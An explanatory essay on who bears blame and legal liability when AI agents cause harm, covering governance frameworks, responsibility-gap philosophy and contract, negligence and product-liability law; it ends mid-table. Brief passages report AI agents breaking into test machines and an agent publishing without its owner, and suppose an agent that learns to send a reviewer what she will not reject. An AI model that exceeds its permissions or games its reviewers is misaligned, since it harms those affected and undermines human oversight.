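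These results fit Thompson's problem better than Elish's. Participants were more likely to blame the machine than the nearest human, unless the human had meant to do harm or had carried it out. But the user in these stories was a private individual who gave an instruction, while Elish writes about employees who supervise a system for someone else. An employer who wants to discipline somebody can't discipline the AI, so the clerk may still take the blame even if most people would not blame her. None of the stories included a deployer such as the shop, so we can't tell from the experiments how much blame would stay with a company that bought the agent from another.

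### Singapore's recommended division of duties

For the deploying organisation itself, IMDA gives an example of how to divide the duties:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Board members, executives and department heads | Set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the rules for escalating problems |
| Product managers and engineers | Design the agent, test it, release it in stages, monitor it and teach people to use it |
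| Security staff | Set basic protections, simulate attacks and look for ways in which an attacker could get in |
| Staff who use the agent | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults promptly |

In the shop's case, the list would make it fairly clear that the managers answer for letting the agent pay customers unattended, and the product team for not noticing the unusual number of refunds. The clerk's duty is to report faults, but she could do that only if someone had shown her the information she needed to recognise one. The list would be harder to apply to the change in the date field. Watching a supplier's release notes could be part of the product team's monitoring or of managing the contract, so the shop would have to name someone to do it.

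IMDA recommends that the deployer use its contracts with outside suppliers to set out each party's responsibilities, including those for security, performance guarantees, data protection and confidentiality. The product should also let the deployer keep control, for example through access keys that work only for certain tasks, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of every tool call. If the contract has gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. If the product lacks these features, the deployer should look for another product, build its own or give the agent less to do.

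This is the last arrangement in the $30,000 example, where one party has the duty to check, only if the contract also includes a penalty. Without a penalty, a clause making the tool provider "responsible for" testing its changes does not change what the provider gains by skipping the tests.

Version 1.5 of the framework includes a case in which an agent's provider and its users divide the work of overseeing it. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and its own engineers use. Tencent set CodeBuddy to require an engineer's approval by default for actions such as editing files, running commands or connecting to a network, but engineers can change these permissions. The software explains complicated commands in plain English and stops for approval of a suspicious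 command even if the engineer has approved it in advance.

The division is sensible because each side handles what it knows. Tencent can recognise commands that are dangerous in general, and the engineer knows whether a particular file matters. If an engineer loosens the defaults and loses a file, both have something to explain, but it is clear what each decided. However, Tencent is both the provider and the employer, so it could set these terms without negotiating.

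### Can a small shop get these terms?

IMDA's advice assumes that a deployer can get information and promises from its suppliers. A bank that spends millions on software can expect to negotiate its contract, but a shop that pays a few hundred dollars a month will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms or find another supplier, whose terms may be no better. The January version's section on suppliers gives no separate advice for such a company. None of the four case studies that Rajah & Tann summarise concerns an ordinary small business that bought its agent from someone else. Two are about large technology companies, one about a government agency and one about a company that sells AI automation.

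Of IMDA's fallback options, changing suppliers is more practical than building an agent in-house, which is unrealistic for most shops and would still leave them dependent on a rented model. Changing suppliers helps when their products differ in what they can do. If a product already offers tool-call logs or restricted access keys to every customer, a shop doesn't have to negotiate for them, so it should compare these features before prices.

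Limiting what the agent does is the option a small shop controls most, because it needs nobody's permission. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, at first let only its own employees use its coding agents, only on low-risk systems and without external tools. It built logging and a safe way to connect approved tools before releasing the agents more widely. A shop can likewise start by letting its agent give only refunds below $20, up to a daily limit, though it loses some of the savings it bought the agent for.

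Customers find information harder to get than features. EDRM (2026), a professional group for people who handle electronic evidence, advises buyers to ask which outside companies test a model, how those tests are kept off the internet, and who is liable if they go wrong. These are good questions, but a small customer may never get answers. Large customers can also lack this information. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers and a direct customer of Irregular, did not know that the test machines were online. If the contract had promised that the machines were offline, that would have helped to settle who should pay, but the machines would still have been connected.

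Small deployers could share the cost of checking an agent. Suppose 100 shops use the same refund agent, and the $30,000 check would save each of them $1,000. No shop would buy it alone, but a trade association could commission it for $300 per shop and share the result with its members. It would be simpler for the agent provider to pay for the check and add the cost to its price, provided the shops could confirm that the check was done.

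## Can harm done by an agent be nobody's fault?

The owner of MJ Rathbun was hard to find, but he had told the agent to publish without asking him. Philosophers have worried about a different case, in which investigators find everyone involved, learn everything they did, and still conclude that nobody deserves blame.

The two cases are easy to confuse because in both the victim has nobody to blame. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a complete record of what every party did, knew and could have found out. If somebody would be at fault given that record, only evidence is missing. If everyone behaved reasonably, nobody is at fault, and better logs would not change that.

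### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines make the second case unavoidable. A responsibility gap is a case in which harm calls for someone to be held responsible but no one meets the conditions. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
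2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict or control some of its actions.
3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias takes the third premise for granted and spends most of the paper on the second. He explains that the maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame. But no manual can list what a machine will do after months of adapting to its surroundings. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors, and a more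 careful programmer could not have prevented them.

Most agents built on language models do not retrain themselves while in use, but the second premise does not require them to. The refund agent's memory changes, and each step it takes depends on what it has just read, so nobody at the shop could have predicted a particular bad refund.

The argument is weakest on what a person has to know to be responsible. It is usually enough to foresee the kind of harm, and the shop can do that. If responsibility required predicting the exact action, the second premise would be true of almost any agent. Matthias considers a similar reply in a footnote, where he accepts that makers can predict errors statistically but says this does not help to settle who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. This is unconvincing, because a haulage company that knows the brakes will fail on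 one in 100 of its lorries is plainly to blame if it sends them all out, even though it cannot say which one will fail.

In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker may be responsible for *selling* the lift if the maker did not properly advertise its dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also thinks society cannot do without learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration, one of his examples, but a shop can pay clerks to handle refunds. His argument shows at most that nobody is to blame for the machine's particular action, so somebody may still be to blame for letting it act.

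### Four gaps instead of one

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Matthias described only one of four gaps. Suppose a city council uses a contractor's agent to review housing-benefit claims, and the agent wrongly stops a family's payments. All four gaps could arise:

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
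| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for doing wrong | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the family why the payments stopped |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their decisions to a public forum | The contractor won't tell elected councillors how the agent selects claims |
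| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | The contractor's engineers think wrongly stopped payments are the council's problem |

Now suppose an inquiry finds that a manager switched off a check against payroll records to clear a backlog, despite her staff's warnings. She can now be blamed, but the caseworker still cannot explain why the agent picked this family, the contractor still keeps the agent's settings secret, and its engineers carry on as before.

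Closing a public accountability gap can also leave a culpability gap in place. The council could force the contractor to disclose everything, and the councillors would get their explanation. If the explanation showed that everyone had taken reasonable care, it would confirm that there was a culpability gap.

The example is realistic. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. They also point out that the problem of many hands created culpability gaps in large bureaucracies and companies long before machines could learn.

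Only the culpability gap is about having nobody to blame, while the two accountability gaps are about missing explanations, which records and disclosure can often supply. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting one technical tool or one new law to close all four gaps. For instance, a law could make the council compensate the family without making it explain why their payments had stopped.

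### Is the deployer to blame?

One reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to deploy the agent, and we can judge whether that decision was careless. If the shop gave an untested agent unlimited access to its bank account, the shop was at fault whatever the agent then did. If the shop tested the agent, capped its spending and watched the results, an occasional bad refund may be nobody's fault, but then it is less clear that anything has gone morally wrong.

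Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, compare such cases to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for such a collapse. Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same for harm done by AI if the technology lowers the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Standards of reasonable care exist for bridges, but the dispute is over whether anyone can set them for AI. They have a point for now, since there is no agreed number of test refunds that a careful shop should run. But a regulator or trade association could set one, so the lack of a standard today does not prove that the gap is permanent.

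### Are the gaps rare or harmless?

The philosopher Königs questioned in 2022 whether responsibility gaps are really a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) counts him among the "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. That seems right for a $40 refund, which the shop can write off. It is harder to accept when the agent has marked a customer as a fraudster, because she may want somebody to admit that they wronged her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people have less reason to be careful if they expect to escape blame, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

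How often these gaps occur is partly an empirical question. Harm is nobody's fault only if everyone took reasonable care or nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. The incidents of summer 2026 are not clear examples. Before the break-ins during Irregular's tests, for instance, neither the testing company nor its customers had made sure that the machines were offline. Many apparent gaps will probably turn out to be cases where the facts were hard to get.

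In a harder case, several people make small mistakes that together do great harm. When the tool provider changed the meaning of its date field, each party could have done slightly better, but none did anything terrible. The blame for a few small lapses does not add up to the harm, so some blame can seem to be missing, but it is not obvious that the two should match. A driver who looks away from the road for a second commits the same lapse whether they kill somebody or hurt no one.

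### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that responsibility gaps exist and cause serious moral problems if nobody addresses them. Writing about healthcare AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, they propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. For example, a doctor could promise her patients in advance that she will answer for a diagnostic tool's errors.

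In the refund case, the head of customer service could write to the customers, correct their records and explain what the shop knows. The customers would then have someone who answers to them, though this would not make him blameworthy. The proposal therefore helps more with accountability than with culpability. It also depends on people volunteering, which an anonymous owner has little reason to do. An employer could also press a junior clerk into volunteering for blame that belongs to someone more senior.

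### Autonomy as an excuse

Talk of autonomous machines can hide who is at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that machine autonomy is a controversial concept and that arguing about it may distract people from other ethical problems with AI. "The agent decided to pay" may accurately describe the weekend's refunds, but it leaves out the person who gave the agent a payment tool and set no daily limit.

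How an agent is described seems to affect people's judgement. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user much less when the hacking was the AI's idea. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the user had not asked for a crime. But a company could exploit it by making its product sound more independent than it is. That is a reason to find out who set an agent's limits before accepting that nobody could have stopped it. It doesn't refute Matthias, though, because an agent can be hard to predict.

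### *The Accountability Horizon*

Tibebu and Shemtaga agree with Matthias and claim to have proved a version of his conclusion. In April 2026, they published a theorem that no way of assigning responsibility can meet four basic conditions once AI agents are autonomous enough.

Their model is a group of people and AI agents connected by arrows that show whose output influences whom. The theorem applies only if some arrows form a loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, the refund agent and a clerk form a loop if the agent recommends refunds, the clerk approves or rejects them, and the agent adjusts its next recommendations to her decisions. If the agent never saw her decisions, there would be no loop, and the theorem would not apply no matter how autonomous the agent was.

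Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Its executive autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two scores is the agent's compound autonomy, A. If a group has several AI agents in such loops, A is the lowest of their compound autonomy values.

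The model divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which can go to AI agents as well as people. Tibebu and Shemtaga require four things of the division:

- Attributability: a party gets a share only if its actions affected how likely the outcome was.
- Foreseeability: a party's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that party did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches a minimum size.
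- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

If the smallest loop contains n parties, the theorem states that no division meets all four conditions when

A > 1 − 1/n.

The proof starts with outcomes that depend only on the parties in the loop, so by attributability everyone else's share is zero. Each party in the loop has to predict a partly unpredictable agent, so Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of them can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A. Foreseeability then limits each share to 1 − A, and n shares add up to at most n(1 − A). This is less than 1 whenever A is above the threshold, which contradicts completeness. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity condition.

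For the clerk and the refund agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scores 0.5 for executive autonomy and 0.8 for epistemic autonomy, A is 0.40. Each party can have a share of up to 0.60, so the two shares can add up to 1. If the agent's executive autonomy rises to 0.9, A becomes 0.72. Each share can then be at most 0.28, so the two add up to at most 0.56 and the other 44% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Half of the 56% that can be assigned goes to the agent, which cannot bear it if Matthias's third premise is right.

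Tibebu and Shemtaga have not measured A for any working system. In their invented examples, a hospital scores 0.175 and a trading firm 0.621, both below a threshold of 0.667. The firm crosses the threshold only after they raise its agents' autonomy.

### Which assumption carries the theorem?

The contradiction comes mainly from combining the foreseeability and completeness conditions, which can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man throws a brick off a roof, knowing there is a 5% chance it will hit someone, and it does. Nobody else's actions made a difference. The foreseeability condition limits his share of responsibility to 5%, and the other 95% belongs to nobody. Hardly anyone would conclude that he is mostly not responsible.

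The condition is wrong to treat the probability of an outcome as a limit on someone's share of responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga support it with a legal theory on which a defendant's liability depends on a different probability, the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Once it is certain that the man threw the brick, the probability that he caused the injury is 100%, even though the injury was unlikely beforehand.

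If the only loop contained four parties instead of two, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and an agent with A = 0.72 would fall below it. Four shares of up to 0.28 can add up to 1.12, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. Adding people would therefore make full responsibility easier to assign, but in practice it usually makes it harder.

Two steps of the proof are also doubtful. One is the limit of 1 − A on what anyone can foresee, which does not seem to follow. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how much information each party has about the outcome, but an outcome can be very likely even if nobody has special information about it. At 300 refunds a day and one error in 1,000, the chance of at least one bad refund within ten days is about 95%. The clerk can foresee that no matter how independent the agent is, yet the theorem would limit her foresight to 28%.

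The proof's other doubtful step is to exclude everyone outside the loop, on the assumption that nothing they do can change how the parties inside it behave. That is true of a bystander, but not of the manager who gave the agent its payment tool or the company that built it. The proof therefore leaves out the people who had the most control over what the agent could do.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that below the threshold, some division always meets the conditions. This claim assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1, but the brick example shows that they need not. Their computer tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups use the same formulas, so the tests check the calculations but not the assumptions. They acknowledge that the tests show only internal consistency.

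Real institutions do not need all of these conditions. A court can convict two burglars of the same burglary without dividing the guilt between them. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga also mention, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. Strict liability can make a company pay even when it is not at fault. Bovens's definition of accountability does not involve shares, and the shop's director can explain the refunds to the board whatever value A has.

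Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the result depends on their conditions. If the shares only had to add up to 50%, the threshold for the two-party loop would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If it were enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility would disappear. The theorem therefore rules out, at best, one rather unusual way of dividing responsibility, and does not show that blame is missing in any actual case.

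Their practical advice is more useful than the theorem. They suggest that AI agents should not observe and adapt to their reviewers' responses while a decision is being made. This is sensible for a simpler reason than the theorem. An agent that adjusts to the clerk's approvals could end up sending her whatever she is least likely to reject.

### Unaccountability built into a system

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reach a similar conclusion without mathematics. They use the term "constitutive unaccountability" for an arrangement of people, technology and rules in which nobody can fill the role of giving explanations and facing consequences. They compare this role to a company director's, which nobody can hold, however capable, unless an institution's rules give it to them. If an arrangement gives nobody the role of answering for an agent, somebody has to change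 the arrangement, because trying harder within it will not help.

Nguyen and colleagues drew on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that can produce such an arrangement. They turned each condition into a question and used the questions to examine OpenClaw and the MJ Rathbun incident, where they found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, nobody had to register the agent, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability.

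The number is less striking than it looks. Two of the questions are whether the AI has the characteristics of a natural person who could bear accountability, and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. On Nguyen and colleagues' own account of AI, the answer to both would be no for any agent. They also acknowledge that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the number.

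They set out to find conditions under which accountability is impossible "regardless of effort", but they place only three of the 20 conditions entirely beyond the reach of any possible arrangement. All three are about holding the AI itself to account, which fails because it cannot experience punishment or feel remorse. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, said, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." Making the AI a legal person would not make it capable of either.

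A fourth condition, unclear or missing regulation, falls partly into the same class, because there is no rule to apply yet, although a parliament can make one. Nguyen and colleagues think the other 16 conditions can be resolved in principle, some with existing measures, such as a clear division of duties within a company, and most by changing laws, incentives or technical systems. They therefore make a good case for Matthias's third premise, that the machine cannot bear responsibility, but do not show that no human can.

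The MJ Rathbun incident is a case of missing evidence. A complete record would have identified the owner, and Nguyen and colleagues write that he could have prevented the agent's behaviour. But their concept explains why Shambaugh could not solve the problem by investigating harder. No record linking the agent to its owner had ever existed, because nobody had been required to create one. For the conditions that no arrangement can remove, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting where such agents may be used.

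## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Courts already order companies to pay in cases where nobody deserves much blame, so making someone liable regardless of fault would not be new. The victim of an agent's mistake can seek compensation through contract, negligence, product liability or an employer's liability for the people who act for it. In every country, what the victim has to prove depends on the route, though the details vary.

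Suppose a hotel company uses an agent to manage its purchasing. It bought the agent from a provider, which built it on another company's model and connected it to a third company's stock-tracking tool. One night the tool reports 9,000 sheets in storage when there are 900. The agent concludes that the hotels have plenty of linen and cancels every order with a small textile mill. The mill has already woven the hotels' name into the sheets, so it cannot sell them to anyone else. It loses $140,000 in materials and wages and $60,000 in expected profit, or $200,000 in all.

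Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. Lawyers call this a pure economic loss, and several of the routes exclude it.

| Route | Whom the mill would sue | What it must prove | Where the agent makes proof hard | Does it cover purely financial loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The hotel company | A contract, a breach and the loss | Hardly anywhere | Yes |
| Negligence | Any of the four companies | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and the loss | Carelessness and causation | Usually not |
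| Product liability | The agent provider, model developer or tool provider | A defect, the damage and a causal link | Defect and causation | No |
| Employer's liability | The employer of someone who did wrong | A wrong that person did in the course of their work | Finding a person who did wrong | Only if the underlying claim does |

### Contract

The mill's best claim is against the hotel company for breach of contract. The mill normally does not have to show that anyone was careless, because a buyer that promises to take goods and then refuses them owes compensation whatever the reason. To prove its claim, the mill needs the orders, the cancellation and its accounts, but not the agent's trace.

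The hotel company gains little by arguing that the agent had no authority to cancel. If the cancellation counts as the company's act, the company broke the contract, and if it doesn't, the orders stand and the company has to pay for the sheets. Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it.

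A company might try to undo an agent's transaction by claiming it was a mistake. Singapore's highest court considered this argument in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate and the platform reversed the trades. The court held that the platform broke its contract. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach works for programs that always follow their rules, as these did, but it is less clear whose knowledge a court should examine when a language model forms its plan at run time.

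The contract may also limit what the mill can recover. If the purchase terms let the hotel company cancel before dispatch by paying for work already done, the mill gets $140,000 and loses its profit. A court may reduce the award further if the mill could easily have avoided some of the loss, for example by calling about a strange 3 a.m. cancellation before it wove the last thousand sheets. If the hotel company is bankrupt, the mill has to seek payment from the other three companies, with which it has no contract.

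### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the mill must prove that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

When an agent causes harm, carelessness is hard to prove because there is no settled standard for how much testing a careful provider does. Causation is hard to prove because the companies hold the agent's traces, and even an expert with a full trace may not find the decisive step. Foreseeability is less of an obstacle, since anyone who gives an agent the power to cancel orders can foresee that it will cancel some wrongly.

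The mill's claim will probably fail for the simpler reason that courts in England, Germany and most of the United States generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. They worry that one mistake could make a company liable to an endless chain of people, such as the mill's yarn supplier, its landlord and the café where its workers eat. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. Courts make exceptions when the two sides have a special relationship, and French law has no general bar on such claims.

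Air Canada lost a case that fell within such an exception. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

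The case supports a narrower claim than the one it is now routinely cited for, which is that companies are responsible for their AI. The chatbot gave information but took no action, the airline submitted no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The case would help a customer who relied on a company's own statement, but it does little for a mill that wants to sue a model developer it has never dealt with.

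### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, if they prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft bills. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, though an agent sold earlier could come under them if a later update substantially modifies it.

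The mill can't use the directive for two reasons. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and it covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Its recitals list pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. Customers whom a refund agent wrongly marks as fraudsters would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. US courts also generally reject product-liability claims for purely financial loss.

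Suppose a clinic's AI purchasing agent cancels a delivery of insulin, the clinic runs out, and a patient falls seriously ill. She can sue the agent provider as the manufacturer. She can also sue the model developer or the tool provider if its component was defective and made the agent defective. Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, so she can claim the full amount from any one of them. She still has to prove that the agent was defective, but she can win against its provider without proving which component failed.

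The directive also makes the defect easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The provider does not disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes a legal requirement to log how the product operates, and for some systems it could include the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight.
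- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her illness, is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant need not explain what makes an AI system hard to understand. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions. For instance, good records could show that the agent had handled the stock data correctly and that a clerk had deleted the order.

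An agent's unpredictability does not excuse its maker, because under the recitals a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The provider also cannot avoid liability by showing that a fault appeared only after the sale, if the fault came from software or updates under its control. But it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Providers of agents will probably test the limits of that defence.

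A single error may also not make a product defective, so a patient who proves only that the agent made a mistake could still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no court has had to decide how many insulin orders in 10,000 a purchasing agent may wrongly cancel. The presumption of a defect for obvious malfunctions may help her, because software that cancels needed medicine for no reason resembles the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes.

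The European Commission had planned a second law for claims outside this directive. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would still have required fault, but it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Companies could have relied on it, and it would have covered any kind of damage that national law compensates. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business like the mill therefore still depends on its country's ordinary rules of proof, even if that country compensates purely financial loss.

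*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that US courts have often refused to treat software as a product. A federal court in Florida departed from this in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. The judge refused to dismiss her product-liability claim, distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether the product was defective.

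Mukherjee and Chang suspect that this ruling may not extend far to purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike design at issue in *Garcia*. One could also argue that it extends readily to them. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product largely because it conveys information and ideas, and canceling an order is much more like a machine's work.

### An employer's liability

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The same rule does not cover AI agents, because it requires a person who committed a wrong, and an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot commit one. Nor is an AI system an "agent" in the legal sense. Mukherjee and Chang explain that legal agency requires two legal persons who both consent to the relationship.

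The mill would therefore have to show that a person's wrongdoing led to the cancellation. For example, an engineer at the hotel company may have let the agent cancel large orders without approval, against company policy. If that was negligent, the company is liable for it. But this would again be a negligence claim, with the same bar on purely financial loss. Companies are also usually not liable in this way for independent suppliers, so the hotel company would not automatically be liable for a careless programmer at the tool provider.

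The search for a person at fault can end with blaming whoever was nearest the machine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Guilt matters much more in a criminal case like this than in a claim for money, but the case closely fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone.

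Courts have had more success treating the *company* behind the software as the one that acts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In May 2025 the same judge let applicants over 40 pursue their age-discrimination claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

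In another Californian case, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI agent that can shop on websites for its users. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The ruling concerned access, not compensation for an agent's mistake, but the judge attributed the agent's visits to Perplexity even though users had asked for them.

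### What two Californian laws change

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the mill sued in California, none of the four companies could use that defense.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section does not create a new right to compensation, so the mill would still have to prove its whole negligence claim and overcome the bar on recovering purely financial loss. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that another person or company was at fault. According to the Senate's analysis, *AB 316* (California Legislature, 2025), a late amendment clarified how the bill affected such defences and evidence.

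Judges will have to distinguish between two similar defenses. A provider can't argue that the agent cancelled the orders autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, and its main evidence for that might be how independently the agent works. DLA Piper (2025) points out that it is unclear how courts will interpret the bar on the first argument. The bar may matter most in jury trials. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less when the AI had chosen the method, and a defendant in California can't openly invite jurors to do the same.

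California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, has even less effect on liability. It requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to be audited, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

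Earlier drafts would have changed much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one draft gave developers a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified their system. A later draft only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim could try to disprove it. The legislature then dropped the presumption too, which seems wise because the developer would often have chosen and paid the certifier. Under the final law, a provider can show the court its audit, and the victim can reply that the auditor never tested what happens when a stock count is wrong by a factor of ten.

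### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Suppose the hotel company pays the mill $200,000 and tries to get the money back from its agent provider. It has to show that the provider broke a promise, and the provider's standard terms may contain very few promises.

Software companies usually exclude certain kinds of loss, such as lost profits and indirect damage, and cap what they owe for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used standard business terms that limit total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the hotel company's provider does the same and charges $1,500 a month, the most it owes is $18,000, and the hotel company bears the other $182,000. The hotel company may bear the full $200,000 if a court treats the payment to the mill as an indirect loss.

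If the provider pays the hotel company $18,000 and the stock tool was to blame, the provider can likewise recover only what its contract with the tool provider allows. The loss tends to stay with the company that had the least bargaining power, which may have had little chance to prevent it. A provider whose liability stops at $18,000 bears only 9% of this loss, too little to justify the $30,000 check in the earlier example, which was worth buying only for a company that bore more than 30%.

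Liability caps can be fair. A provider that charges $1,500 a month could not offer that price if every customer might claim millions. The hotel company also knows better than the provider how much a wrong cancellation would cost, and it can limit the agent's permissions. A higher cap for the few actions that can do serious damage would be a sensible compromise, and a large customer could ask for one.

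The EU's directive forbids contract terms that exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer may agree not to pass a claim on to the small software company that supplied a component. The patient in the insulin case would still get her full compensation, but a small tool provider might pay nothing towards it.

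Insurance is the other way to shift a loss to someone else, but insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader clause for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Read literally, the clause could exclude the hotel company's loss even if the only AI involved was inside the tool provider's product.

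If an exclusion applies, the hotel company still owes the mill the same amount but has to pay it from its own funds, and if it can't, the mill goes unpaid. The Verisk exclusions would make no difference here, since ordinary general liability insurance covers mainly injury and property damage. The hotel company would need a policy for professional or technology errors. Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, for instance, Armilla began offering policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. If such policies become common, insurers will have a reason to ask about an agent's permissions and logs before setting a price, which is more scrutiny than most small companies' agents get now.

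### Can a court infer fault from the agent's behaviour?

Mukherjee and Chang think that agents break the link on which fault depends. A user gives a general instruction, the agent chooses the harmful act, and the agent has neither a guilty mind nor money. Some scholars would solve this by making AI systems legal persons that carry their own insurance. Mukherjee and Chang reject that because it could shield the humans who built and used the system. They propose that courts examine the agent's observable characteristics as evidence about those humans, an approach they call Operational Agency:

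| What the court examines | What it stands in for | Possible evidence in the linen case |
|---|---|---|
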